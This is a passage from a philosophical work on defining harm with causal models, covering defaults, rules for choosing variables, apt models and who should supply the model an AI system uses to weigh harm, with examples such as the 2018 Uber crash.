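In the harm cases, better variables cannot replace the default. Robin's lack of clubs depends on Batman's decision in the but-for sense, so H2 holds in every conservative extension. Suppose we add $R$, which is 1 if Batman has promised Robin the clubs. The promise may influence what Batman does, but Robin still gets the clubs exactly when Batman gives them, so H2 holds with or without a promise. The promise can change the verdict only by affecting H1, the utilities or the test of causation.

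The simplest way is through H1. Beckers and colleagues mention in a footnote that the default should be a function of the context, although a single number is enough for their examples. A modeller could set $d = R$, so that the default is 1 after a promise and 0 otherwise. A single model then covers both stories, and anyone can check the rule $d = R$ against new stories. But the rule is a claim about what promises entitle people to, and no intervention on the variables could test it.

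A modeller could also put the custom into the utilities. Suppose an American waiter's evening is worth 0.3 without the tip and 0.6 with it, while a European waiter's is worth 0.6 and 0.9 because the wage is higher. With a default of 0.5 for everyone, the missing tip harms only the American. The puzzle disappears because the two stories no longer have the same utilities. But H1 still depends on the default of 0.5, and the method gives the wrong verdict if a European restaurant pays badly. Leaving no tip there would count as harm even though nobody in the country tips.

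Alternatively, the modeller could set the default at 1 for everyone and add normality to H2. If giving Robin clubs unprompted is less normal than keeping them, then keeping them does not count as a cause of his lacking them. It does count for the caddy, because giving Robin the clubs is normal for him. This works better than a low default if Batman posts the clubs as a surprise and a thief takes the parcel. If the default is Robin's utility without clubs, H1 fails for the thief as well. A normality ranking can distinguish the thief from Batman, because leaving other people's parcels alone is normal. But we can then clear Batman in the original story only by denying that his decision caused Robin to go without clubs, when it plainly did. It seems better to accept the causal claim and deny the harm, as Beckers and colleagues do.

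Normality is also at least as flexible as the default utility. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour who doesn't water a homeowner's flowers, which die in hot weather. Some philosophers have held that omissions like this are never causes, others that they always are, others that they are causes of a secondary kind, and others that they are causes only if the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Everyone accepts the same equation, but Halpern and Hitchcock can reproduce all four positions by changing how normal it is for the neighbour to water the flowers, or how much differences in normality matter.

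### Do adjustable defaults assume the verdict?

Beckers and colleagues call the flexibility of the default a feature of their account. A critic can reply that in the golf story H2 holds whatever the default is, so choosing a default of 0 is the same as deciding that Batman did no harm.

The criticism is fair if the only reason for the choice is that the verdict sounds right. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's distinction between norms, a department's policy on pens can inform a judgment about who caused a problem, because we can tell who broke the policy without knowing who caused the problem. A rule against causing problems could not, since we would need the causal judgment first to tell who broke it. Similarly, we can find out whether there is a 20% tipping custom or whether Batman habitually buys clubs before asking about harm, but we can't identify "whatever Robin must have in order not to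 be harmed" without first judging what would harm him.

Even an independent standard can be ambiguous. Beckers and colleagues appeal to what Robin is entitled to expect, but with the American waiter they also mention how often he gets a tip. These two standards usually agree. Halpern and Hitchcock report a question from the philosopher Jonathan Livengood about a case where they don't, in which a neighbour agrees to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable. Nobody predicts that she will do it, though she ought to. A customer who is notorious for never tipping raises the same question about harm. He never harms the waiter if the default is what the waiter can predict, but harms him every time if the default is what the waiter is owed. On the first reading, people could avoid doing harm by getting a bad reputation.

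The second reading seems closer to what people mean. But if withholding the tip harmed the waiter only because Batman owed it, the harm cannot also explain why he owed it.

Some disagreements about harm may also be wrongly attributed to the default. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by euthanising him disagree about the default. But many who deny the harm think death is better for this patient than continued agony. That is a claim about utilities, and if it is true and agony is the only alternative, H2 fails at every default. Lowering the default to the utility of death also gives the verdict that the doctor does no harm, but, as with the missed tumour, it gives the same verdict for anyone else who causes the death.

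That side effect limits how freely anyone can adjust a default if the same default applies to every act that could have led to the outcome. Beckers and colleagues let the default vary with the context, so the limit holds only if the people applying the definition agree beforehand to use the same default for all those acts.

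## A badly chosen variable, and the rules proposed for good models

Choosing a strange variable is a way to misuse a causal model, as is choosing a default to suit the verdict. A strange variable can lead to the conclusion that someone caused an injury they had nothing to do with.

### Two strangers and a light switch

Alan slams a car door on Ben's hand and breaks his finger. At the same moment Dora, who lives in another town and has never met either man, switches on her kitchen light. Let $A$ be 1 if Alan slams the door, $B$ be 1 if Ben's finger breaks, $D$ be 1 if Dora presses the switch and $E$ be 1 if the light comes on. The equations are $B = A$ and $E = D$, and all four variables are 1. Ben's utility is 1 if his finger is whole and 0 if it breaks, and the default utility is 1. Alan strictly harmed Ben, and Dora did not harm him at all.

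We can replace $A$ with a variable $X$, which is 1 if $A$ and $D$ have the same value and 0 if they differ. Anyone who knows $X$ and $D$ can work out $A$, so the swap seems to lose nothing. The context now sets $X$ and $D$, and $B$ is 1 if $X$ and $D$ are equal and 0 otherwise. In the actual context, both $X$ and $D$ are 1. If we set $D$ to 0, $X$ stays at 1, so $B$ is 0. In this model, Ben would have been fine if Dora had left her light off. Dora therefore strictly harmed him under H1 to H3, and also harmed him under the counterfactual comparative account. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of 1 if the default action is to leave the light off.

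The equations come from Halpern's simplified version of an example in the philosopher Ned Hall's *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007). Hall called the conclusion that $D$ causes $B$ "plainly silly" and added that it looks no less silly to someone who insists that causal claims are always relative to a model.

Halpern disagrees, and tells two stories about a poll of two voters. In one, a pollster interviews each voter, so the second interview doesn't affect what the tabulator records about the first voter. In the other, instead of interviewing the first voter, a pollster asks an acquaintance who knows only whether the two voters agree, and she says they do. The second voter turns out to prefer the Democrats, so the tabulator records the first as a Democrat too. In this story $X$ stands for the acquaintance's report, and Halpern finds it perfectly reasonable that the second voter's interview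 is a cause of the entry about the first. The interview could even be a cause of harm, if the first voter's boss saw the entry and fired that voter.

The equations with $X$ fit that story but not Dora's, because one of them is false on either reading of $X$. If $X$ represents whether the slam and the light actually match, switching off the light changes $X$, so the equation for $X$ has to include $D$. If $X$ represents only whether the context would have made them match, $X$ stays at 1 without the light, but Ben's finger still breaks, so the equation for $B$ is wrong.

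Correcting the equation for $X$ is not enough. Suppose $X$ is 1 if $D$ matches what the context makes Alan do. Setting $D$ to 0 now changes $X$ to 0 and leaves $B$ at 1, so Dora does not harm Ben on the counterfactual comparative account. But AC2 allows us to hold $X$ at its actual value of 1 while setting $D$ to 0, and $B$ is then 0. H2 therefore holds again, and so does H3, since Ben would have been no worse off without the light. Dora has strictly harmed him in a model whose equations are all true. With her light off, $X$ can be 1 only if Alan doesn't slam the door, so we end up blaming Dora for what Alan did. In the poll, by contrast, the acquaintance's report is a separate event, which could have stayed the same whatever the second voter said.

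Hall is right, then, that an unreasonable verdict is not excused by being relative to a model. Halpern accepts Hall's main point, that a bad choice of variables leads to unreasonable answers. Both need a way to tell bad choices from good ones.

### Rules for choosing variables

Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a lawyer who argues in court that faulty brakes caused an accident. She has to justify her model, and her opponent has to know what counts as a legitimate objection to it. Halpern and Hitchcock propose several rules for such arguments.

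A model needs enough variables to distinguish between the possible accounts of what happened. If two gunmen fire at a man and one of them kills him, a prosecutor needs a variable whose value depends on which gunman killed him, such as the side on which the bullet entered his body. The time of death might also work.

A variable's range of values has to capture the differences that matter to other variables. In an example from Jonathan Schaffer, a sergeant and a major both order soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. They would obey the major if the orders conflicted, but a model in which each officer either orders a march or gives no order can't represent a conflict. Each officer's variable needs a third value for some other order. The number of values needed depends on what else is in the model. If a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only with a solid push, two values for the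 push are enough. If he has also forgotten to turn off an alarm that any push will trigger, the variable needs three values: no push, an ordinary push and a solid push.

A variable's values can also carry presuppositions. A variable for whether Jones dies just before his 80th birthday or lives on has no value if he was never born, so a model with that variable can't imply that his birth caused his death, or that being born harmed him by causing it.

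Different variables must not stand for logically related events. Suppose one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another records whether she says it loudly. An intervention could then set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", which makes no sense. But the values of a single variable must exclude one another. If a modeller replaces $SH$ and $BH$ in the bottle example with one variable for whose rock hits, the model can't represent both rocks hitting, or neither. Suzy's throw then no longer counts as a cause, because showing that it was one requires a comparison in which neither rock hits.

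Timing can cause similar trouble. A careless camper will go camping in June and start a forest fire, unless a fire in May keeps him away. If a single variable $F$ stands for a fire at any time and $C$ for his trip, the equations are $C = 1 - F$ and $F = C$, which have no solution. Giving $F$ separate values for May and June doesn't help much, because the model then implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of June. Using two variables, one for each month, removes the problem.

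Finally, verdicts should settle as the modeller adds variables. If a verdict keeps alternating as the models grow, Halpern and Hitchcock think a lawyer can fairly object to an opponent who stops at the seventh model. If the verdict stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept the model where it settled. They suspect that adding variables changes a verdict only if it creates a new path. A variable for a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire wouldn't create one, but $SH$ and $BH$ did.

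This last rule is weaker for harm than it looks, because no conservative extension of a model overturns a finding that a single event did harm. Even the finding that a butler's sneeze killed Batman is therefore stable.

It isn't always obvious how to apply the rules. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss an engineer who throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as scheduled. To apply the example to harm, suppose a man has caught his foot in the rails past where they rejoin, and the train kills him. If the model contains only the switch and the death, the switch made no difference to the death, so the engineer did no harm.

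Suppose the model also has variables for whether the train is on the left track and whether it is on the right. If we hold fixed that the train was not on the right track and leave the switch alone, the train is on neither track and the man lives, so the engineer strictly harmed him. Halpern and Hitchcock object that these two variables are arguably not independent, because a train can't be on both tracks at once. They would instead use variables for whether each track is blocked. Neither track was blocked, and if we hold that fixed, the man dies whatever the engineer does. Under the modified definition, the engineer again did not harm him.

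### Which earlier disputes the rules settle

The rules settle some disputes about intermediate events. In the Batman example, the five-variable model can distinguish between the rival accounts of what killed him, unlike the three-variable model. By the same reasoning, a model of Treatments 1 and 2 should record whether the drug or the disease killed the patient. Doctors would still have to determine what Treatment 2 does to the disease in allergic patients.

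It is less clear that the model of Bob's crash needs $FH$ and $CH$, because the outcome in the coarse model already has different values for hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car. The rules also don't determine how to describe Barney's pills, since they allow either one variable with four values or two variables with two values each.

These rules can't decide between the no-effect and reversal models of the coin-toss drug, since both models have the same variables and ranges. For defaults, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest looking at what usually happens, moral judgments, the policies of institutions, and how organs or machine parts are supposed to work. The law sometimes supplies the standard. If a seat belt breaks in a fatal crash, a court could treat the belt as a cause of the death if it was weaker than the legal minimum, and would otherwise blame the circumstances of the accident.

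That leaves the disputes about options, such as Betty's gentler rescue and Bob's alert. The rule about ranges requires a variable to express the differences that affect other variables, but not to list everything the person could have done.

### Accurate relative to what was possible

Jenn McDonald's *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* gives a stricter requirement for apt causal models, which are models good enough for their verdicts to count as true of the real situation. McDonald starts from the widely shared view that an apt model must at least be accurate, and she breaks accuracy into three conditions. The values the model assigns to its exogenous variables must describe what actually happened, the counterfactuals that follow from its equations must be true, and the interpretation of its variables must be permissible.

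In a permissible interpretation, the values of each variable must also exclude one another, different variables must stand for distinct things, and each variable's range must be exhaustive, meaning that it covers every alternative. The first two conditions are close to Halpern and Hitchcock's rules. The third seems to settle Betty's case. If Veronica could have pulled Betty out without breaking her arm, the two-option range isn't exhaustive, so the model isn't apt.

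But McDonald shows that each condition depends on what one counts as possible. Suppose one switch controls two lamps, and a single piece of copper wire can close either circuit but not both. With only that wire, the lamps can't both be on, so a single variable has to cover them. If there could have been a second piece of wire, both lamps could have been on at once, so each needs its own variable, even though the actual lamps are the same.

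The truth of an equation can vary in the same way. Alice, a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks. If we hold fixed what the factory makes, it is true that she would peck if the chip were red, because the only red chips it makes are scarlet. If the chip could have been any colour, this is false, because it could have been another shade of red. McDonald calls the set of possibilities we leave open a "modal profile" and concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a modal profile.

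The forced choice between two children resembles the lamps. If we hold the ultimatum fixed, only one child can live, so a single variable must represent both lives, and the choice did not harm the chooser. If both children might have lived, each life needs its own variable, and the choice strictly harmed her. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald treats the train the same way. If there is only one train, the two tracks can't both be occupied, and throwing the switch did not cause the train's arrival. If there could have been another train, the tracks need separate variables, and throwing the switch was a cause of the arrival.

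This is a problem for existing theories, most of which count one event as a cause of another if at least one apt model gives that result. Because none of them restricts the modal profile, they imply that the chip's being red caused Alice to peck, although red seems too general to be the cause.

In McDonald's other case, the Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant, but he eats biscuits instead and the plant dies. The greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:20, and biscuits are available only during that time, in a tearoom 20 minutes' run away. He cannot do both, so a model may treat eating biscuits and watering the plant as two values of one variable. In that model, eating the biscuits killed the plant. If the Queen's utility depends on her plant and the default is a living plant, eating the biscuits also harmed her. If he could have done both, the biscuits would be irrelevant,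 as most people would say.

McDonald makes causation itself relative to a modal profile. Eating the biscuits was a cause given the locks and the layout of the palace, but not given that he could have both eaten and watered. Everyday causal claims leave the profile unstated. She expects people to prefer profiles that hold fixed only common facts, because causal claims based on peculiar facts, such as a biscuit timetable, are of little use in other situations.

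Some philosophers would instead require apt models to include only "serious" possibilities, which might exclude the second train. McDonald points out that if what counts as serious depends on us, so does actual causation. It is also hard to say which possibilities are serious. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, by Andreas and Günther, describes a hiker who ducks when a boulder rolls towards her and is unhurt. If we hold the rolling boulder fixed but suppose that it never came loose, she doesn't duck and it hits her, so by this test its coming loose caused her to escape injury. One reply is that a boulder rolling without having come loose is too far-fetched. But to show that Suzy broke the bottle, we have to suppose that Billy's accurate throw doesn't hit it even though Suzy never threw, and Andreas and Günther ask why that is any less far-fetched.

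### A verdict that survives the loss of a variable

In *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) wants to avoid this kind of relativity with a theory that gives the same verdict in every correct model containing the cause and the effect. He starts by identifying "inessential" variables, which a modeller can leave out without making a correct model incorrect.

An exogenous variable is inessential if, after we replace it with its actual value, every remaining equation can still produce each value of the variable it determines. For example, a match lights only if someone strikes it and oxygen is present. If oxygen is present, we can drop the oxygen variable, because the match still lights if struck and stays unlit otherwise. If oxygen is absent, the variable is essential, because dropping it would leave an equation on which the match never lights.

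An endogenous variable is inessential if it has a single direct cause and at most one direct effect, and the cause doesn't also affect that effect directly. The remaining equations must again be able to produce every value. For example, a correct model can omit the current and the hot filament between a light switch and a lit room. The variable for whether the cannonball killed Batman is essential because it depends both on the ball and on whether his heart had stopped. Gallow rejects models that omit such a variable because they imply that the two events act along separate paths. This is a firmer reason than Halpern and Hitchcock's rule for preferring the five-variable Batman model.

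The definition of Beckers and colleagues fails Gallow's test in the stolen wallet example. $A$ is 1 if the pickpocket takes the wallet, $X$ is 1 if the accomplice does, and $B$ is 1 if the tourist loses it. We can add a variable $Z$ for whether the wallet ends up in the pickpocket's bag, so that $Z = A$, $X = 1 - A$ and $B = \max(Z, X)$. The theft still did harm in this model, because we can hold $X$ at 0. But $X$ is inessential because its only direct cause is $A$, its only direct effect is $B$, and $A$ doesn't affect $B$ directly. Without $X$, the equation for $B$ becomes $B = \max(Z, 1 - A)$. Setting $A$ to 0 now makes $B$ equal 1 whether or not we hold $Z$ fixed, so by the definition the theft did no harm. Gallow finds the same weakness in every earlier theory of causation based on causal models.

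He instead traces a chain of steps from cause to effect, taking one equation at a time. He holds the equation's other inputs at their actual values and checks whether changing one input would change the result. In the model without $X$, $Z$ depends on $A$, and $B$ depends on $Z$ because the other term is 0 when $A$ is 1. The chain therefore runs from the theft to the loss. If the modeller removes $Z$ and keeps $X$, the equation is $B = \max(A, X)$ with $X$ at 0, and the loss depends on the theft in one step. The modeller can't remove both variables, because removing either one makes the other essential.

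Gallow needs further conditions to avoid counting too many events as causes in chains like this. Chris smokes, gets cancer, has chemotherapy and survives. Each event depends on the one before, but smoking didn't cause him to survive. In another case, a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The bite explains why he used his left hand rather than his right, but the taxi stopped because he hailed it rather than not hailing it. Gallow requires the contrasts to match from one step to the next, and here they don't.

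The theory also relies on a distinction between default values and departures from them. Gallow concedes that such a theory is incomplete without an independent account of that distinction. He works mostly with imaginary neurons, for which the default is not to fire, but people disagree about what the default is for a waiter's tip or Robin's golf clubs.

The main criticism is of this dependence on defaults. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, describes it as bringing a normative parameter into the metaphysics, and thinks anyone who believes causation is independent of us has reason to resist it. Hitchcock (2009), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, gave six counterexamples to an earlier theory of Hall's based on the same distinction. Andreas and Günther, who defend a rival theory that doesn't rely on counterfactuals, consider Gallow's theory the strongest competitor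 to their own, but dispute its handling of joint causes, switches and preventions.

Even if the theory succeeds, it deals with only part of the problem. Betty's two models have the same variables but differ in the range of values one variable can take, so removing inessential variables cannot turn one model into the other.

### From many apt models to one verdict

If several apt models of a case give different verdicts about harm, someone who wants a single answer has to combine them. The table applies four ways of doing so to the engineer, whose switch made no difference to the man's death, and to the pickpocket, whose accomplice was ready to take the wallet.

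| Rule | Engineer | Pickpocket |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in at least one apt model | harm, if a second train was possible | harm |
| Harm in every apt model | no harm | no harm, if the two-variable model is apt |
| Harm relative to a modal profile | depends on whether a second train was possible | depends on whether the accomplice could have held back |
| A definition that doesn't vary, based on Gallow's theory | no harm | harm |

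Requiring only one apt model follows the usual practice in theories of causation. Gallow points out that this makes causation easy to establish and hard to rule out, because showing that someone was not a cause means checking every apt model. Under this rule, the verdict goes against the engineer because one permissive modal profile is enough.

Hall's approach to causation required all the models to agree. Applied to harm, that rule clears the engineer, but it can also reduce harm to a but-for test. In a model that contains only an action and an outcome, actual causation is the same as but-for dependence. A finding of harm in that model carries over to every conservative extension of it, while a finding of no harm rules out agreement that the action was harmful. So if the two-variable model is apt and the others are conservative extensions of it, an action is harmful in every apt model exactly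 when the outcome is below the default and would have been better but for the action. Beckers and colleagues adopted actual causation to avoid this but-for test, which clears the pickpocket.

The answers in the last row are probably the ones most people would give. This is weak evidence for the theory, because Gallow designed it to count preempting events as causes and switches as non-causes.

Some of these rules imply that harm is underdetermined, and others don't. If causation is relative to a modal profile, the plain question of whether the engineer harmed the man is underdetermined. McDonald holds that there is no categorical fact about what caused what, but that once someone has chosen a profile, the answer is not up to us. She calls this realism without objectivity. As with contextualism about harm, one can say that the plain question is incomplete and that every completed version has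 an answer. But a law that forbids causing harm without naming a profile leaves the engineer's case open, even if everyone knows all the facts about the railway.

Accepting the first two rules doesn't mean conceding underdetermination, as long as the facts determine which models are apt. Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that the facts fully determine this, because they think the choice of variables remains partly subjective. If careful people can disagree about whether the two-variable model of the theft is apt, requiring every apt model to agree doesn't resolve their disagreement, because they still have to decide which models are apt. A court could find harm when all the candidate models show harm, find no harm when none of them do, and otherwise leave the matter undecided. That would be an honest policy, and a court that adopted it would be conceding underdetermination in the undecided cases.

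Gallow's approach is the firmest denial that verdicts of harm depend on the choice of model, at least in disputes about which variables to include. Its verdicts are as determinate as its defaults, so someone who thinks custom decides what a waiter can expect will also think custom helps decide what harmed the waiter.

Someone could accept all this about harm and still think the underlying causal structure is objective. McDonald notes that one can be an antirealist about actual causes and a realist about that structure. Halpern and Hitchcock similarly regard the results of interventions as objective. They dismiss metaphysical questions, such as whether a push and a hard push are one event or two, as "pseudoproblems", and would rather ask which variables correctly describe the effects of pushing.

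None of the four rules helps with the coin-toss drug. If each patient has definite potential outcomes, at most one of the no-effect and reversal models is accurate, and a rule for combining apt models doesn't apply to an inaccurate one. There is then a fact about whether the drug harmed the patient who died, but the evidence is not enough to determine it.

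## Who should fix the model an AI system reasons with

An AI system that weighs harm before it acts needs one set of variables and equations to calculate with, so it can't leave a case undecided, as a court can, when careful people disagree about which model is apt. Either someone supplies the variables and equations, or the system learns them from data and bases its verdicts about harm on a model that nobody has read.

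### Harm in the system's own model

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can learn about a system's internal causal model from its behaviour. They assume that the system behaves as if it had such a model and chose the action with the highest expected utility in it, but they make no claim about how the software works inside. They also assume "grounding", meaning that the internal model correctly predicts what follows from each action in the training environment. The observer has data on the results of every action, including the utility.

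They then define harm relative to the internal model. Let $Y_{d}$ be 1 if action $d$ would turn out well and 0 if it would turn out badly. The counterfactual harm gap of an action $d_1$, compared with a baseline $d_0$ in circumstances $c$, is

$$\Omega(d_1,d_0,c)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\bigl[\max\{0,\ Y_{d_0}-Y_{d_1}\}\mid c\bigr].$$

This is expected harm as Richens, Beard and Thompson define it, except that the probabilities $\hat P$ come from the system's model and may not match the world.

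In an appendix, Bellot and colleagues add a causal harm gap, $\hat P(Y_{d_1}=y_1 \mid D=d_0,\ Y=y_0,\ c)$, where $D$ is the action the system took, $y_1$ is now the harmful outcome and $y_0$ the harmless one. When the system chose the baseline and the outcome was harmless, the gap is the probability, according to the system's model, that the other action would have led to the harmful outcome. They present it as a version of Beckers, Chockler and Halpern's account, but it holds no other variables fixed, so it is closer to the but-for test than to H2. It would not register Batman's heart attack as harm, because he would have died without it.

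The coin-toss drug shows how much the internal model matters. Suppose a system has learned that the recovery rate is 50% with the drug and 50% without it, and the baseline is to withhold the drug. The system's internal model could be either the no-effect model or the reversal model.

| Internal model | Counterfactual harm gap | Causal harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| No-effect | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | 0.5 | 1 |

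Both actions have an expected utility of 0.5 in either model, so an engineer also can't tell from the system's choices which model it uses. An engineer who assumes the no-effect model could approve the system as harmless, even though in the system's own model, half of the people who take the drug die from it and would have lived without it.

### What behaviour reveals about perceived harm

The paper's introduction says that an observer provably can't infer a system's perception of harm from its behaviour alone. The theorems support a weaker claim, that behaviour constrains both harm gaps but doesn't determine their exact values.

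The formula printed for the counterfactual gap contains an error. If both actions always succeed, it gives a harm of at least 1, although the definition gives 0. The definition implies the same limits as a trial with two recovery rates. For the disease that kills 50% of untreated patients and 20% of treated ones, those limits are again 0 and 20% of patients. Its causal harm gap could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, since half of all patients would live untreated. For the coin-toss drug, the causal gap could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the behaviour gives no information about it.

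A system's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues define a counterfactual fairness gap as the change in expected utility if a person had belonged to a different group. On a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1, the range of gaps consistent with a system's behaviour always has a width of 1 and includes 0. An observer can therefore never conclude from behaviour that a system believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are nearly fair.

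An observer would learn a little more from a system that gives harm extra weight. If the system maximises $U-\lambda h$ and treats patients who have this disease, the observer can infer that $\lambda h$ is at most 0.3, the gain in the survival rate. But an observer who doesn't know the weight $\lambda$ can't tell whether the system calculates little harm or calculates a lot and gives it little weight.

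A system's behaviour in training is also a poor guide to what it will do in new conditions. In the main example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient, and blood pressure influences the result. The paper gives two internal models that make the same predictions for every type of patient in training, where treatment 0 works for 40% and treatment 1 for 60%. They also give the same verdict on harm, because treatment 1 fails for one type in five that treatment 0 would have helped. The system is then used for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at one level. For these patients, the two models predict the following results, where 1 means the treatment works.

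| Patient type | First model, treatment 0 | First model, treatment 1 | Second model, treatment 0 | Second model, treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With treatment 0 as the baseline, treatment 1 harms nobody in the first model and 60% of patients in the second. A system with the first model would give treatment 1, and a system with the second would give treatment 0. An observer of the training data can infer only that the system's expected success rate for treatment 1 minus its expected rate for treatment 0 is between −0.4 and 0.8. If the internal model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1, the range becomes −0.55 to 0.88. Watching the system in more environments narrows the range. If the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, without learning what,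 the observer can't rule out any choice.

These results probably understate the difficulty, because they assume that the internal model contains the same variables that the observer records. This assumption hardly matters for the two gaps, which involve only the action and the outcome, but it matters a lot for H2. A self-driving car could steer into the same fence whether or not its internal model has a variable for hitting the other car, but the steering would count as harm only under the model with that variable.

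### The developer's model

The developer is the obvious candidate to supply a model, since she knows the system and decides what it records. *Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) works through the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road. The software repeatedly misclassified her, and the safety driver was not watching the road. The Volvo chassis had its own collision-avoidance system, which Uber had turned off to test its own software.

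The paper compares three designs for such a car. The driver can take over at any time in the first, gives input that passes through the software in the second, and has no control in the third. Let $S$, $E$ and $D$ be 1 if the software, the emergency brake and the driver, respectively, act to avoid a collision, and let $T$ be 1 if the car changes course. The first design has $T=\max(S,E,D)$, and the third has $T=\max(S,E)$. If none of the three acts, the driver's inaction harms the pedestrian in the first design but not in the third. It also harms the pedestrian in the second design if the software brakes whenever the driver asks it to.

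Kacianka finds that the third design makes accountability clearest, but observes that a manufacturer may prefer the other two because keeping a human in the loop blurs its own accountability. This is a more serious concern than biased modelling, because a developer can change who caused an accident by redesigning the car, and so be cleared even when the model is accurate.

The example also shows, by accident, how easily a modeller can attribute harm to the wrong party. The paper uses one variable, $U$, for Uber's influence on both the software and the emergency brake. If $U$ is 1, the software avoids the collision and the emergency brake is off. If $U$ is 0, the software does nothing and the brake follows Volvo's setting. A crash therefore requires $U=0$, and the brake can only have failed because Volvo left it off. In this model Volvo harmed Herzberg, since enabling the brake would have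 saved her.

In the real crash, Uber had turned the brake off. We can represent this with a variable $B$, which is 1 if Uber disables the brake, and a variable $V$, which is 1 if Volvo supplies it switched on, so that $E=\min(V,1-B)$. Both $V$ and $B$ are now 1. Setting $V$ to 0 doesn't help anyone, so Volvo did no harm. If Volvo is right that its system would have prevented the crash, setting $B$ to 0 saves Herzberg, so disabling the brake strictly harmed her. The authors' prose treats Volvo as ruled out, and they had nothing to gain from the slip, but a company's engineers could make the same slip and gain a lot from it.

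Kacianka recommends that others discuss, and ideally peer review, every causal model, and acknowledges that this raises questions about the bias of modellers and "who is allowed to create the models". The paper leaves those questions open and assumes a correct model. Peer review would likely have caught the double use of $U$, but it works less well on a variable that nobody outside the company knows about.

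One of the paper's proposals makes that problem worse. If a variable has no influence on the outcome in the model, the developer can justify not recording it, which saves storage and may protect people's privacy. This is reasonable for a driver's religion. But if the model is wrong and the variable does influence the outcome, the developer will lack the data that would have exposed the mistake.

### Standards before the event and courts after it

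A regulator can fix parts of a model in advance and for everyone, which stops the parties from choosing them to suit a case. Standards of conduct, such as those for seat-belt strength or the 10-second warning for drivers, help set a default or establish what is normal, but they don't change which variables are in the model. A rule about which data a car must record does affect the choice of variables, because nobody can work out what happened in a crash from variables whose values are lost. A regulator who requires cars to record whether the emergency brake was on, and who turned it off, has in effect put both variables into every later model of a crash.

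Standards fail in cases nobody foresaw, and regulators depend on manufacturers for much of their information. Standards can also protect a company that complies with a bad rule. If the rule sets the default action, compliance never counts as harm under the formula of Richens, Beard and Thompson.

In court, each side proposes a model and attacks the other's, with the facts of one case in front of them. Halpern and Hitchcock take this as the setting in which people most need rules for good models. They note that the law already supplies several kinds of norms, such as the terms of the contract in contract law and, often, the conduct of a "reasonable person" in accident law. If a pedestrian who is crossing legally jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander, the pedestrian isn't liable, because a reasonable person would have jumped too.

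That case suggests that a court needs less from a causal model than an AI system that subtracts harm from utility. The bystander would have been fine if the pedestrian had stood still, so under H1 to H3 the pedestrian strictly harmed him. A court can accept that and still deny liability, or it can use normality to find that the jump was not a cause, because jumping was the normal thing to do. Either way, the pedestrian is not liable. The AI system has no separate step for deciding liability, so the difference between "harmed but not liable" and "did not harm" changes what it does.

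The ranking of worlds by normality also needs scrutiny. Halpern and Hitchcock concede that a modeller who is free to choose the ranking can defeat any causal claim by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative that would support the claim. They answer that research on how people judge causes limits which rankings anyone can defend, though they don't expect it to narrow the choice to one.

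The larger problem with courts is that a judgment comes years after the system has acted. It also covers only one decision out of perhaps millions. The court usually relies on models the parties supply, and both parties may have left out the same option, as Bob and the manufacturer did with the brakes.

### The people affected

Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context. Socio-Technical Perspectives on Structural Causal Models*, would give the social groups that have to live with a system a say in choosing its causal model. They draw on American pragmatism, a school of philosophy that judges beliefs by how they work in practice. The pragmatist John Dewey held that when we say one event caused another, we pick two points out of an endless chain to solve some problem. An account of the Uber crash could start with the late braking, with the driver starting the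 car, or with the engineers who assembled it, and it could end later, with internal bleeding and a lack of oxygen to the brain. Poechhacker and Kacianka conclude that we should ask whose problem a model solves, and that choosing one calls for a broad discussion among the groups concerned.

They apply this to the same three diagrams of the Uber car. They think many people would find the diagram without human control most intuitive, because "autonomous" suggests that the car acts by itself. Carmakers and insurers would probably prefer a diagram that includes the driver. They call all three diagrams valid simplifications of a complex reality.

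I don't think that is right for these diagrams. Kacianka introduced them as three designs for a car that differ in whether the driver could change its course, which an engineer can check by pressing the brake pedal. If the driver could have stopped the car, the diagram without human control is wrong about that car, however many people find it intuitive. The argument is much stronger for choices that no experiment can settle, such as whether to include the layout of the road or the decision to have one safety driver in the car. Critics raised both after the crash.

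The affected person also has the best claim to set the utilities, since the definitions of harm measure how things went for her, and she may know of options that an engineer would miss. But like any accuser, she has an interest in a model with a wide range of options and many intermediate variables. Several affected people can disagree, and some, like Herzberg, have died. Poechhacker and Kacianka offer no procedure for turning people's own understanding of events into a causal model, and list it as a question for future research.

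### Letting the system choose its variables

The last candidate is the system itself. In one sense this is unavoidable, because earlier work by Richens and Everitt, cited by Bellot and colleagues, implies that a system able to solve its task in many different environments can be described by a causal model, even if nobody wrote one for it. Learned variables may also predict better than a committee's list, and they are available when the system makes a decision.

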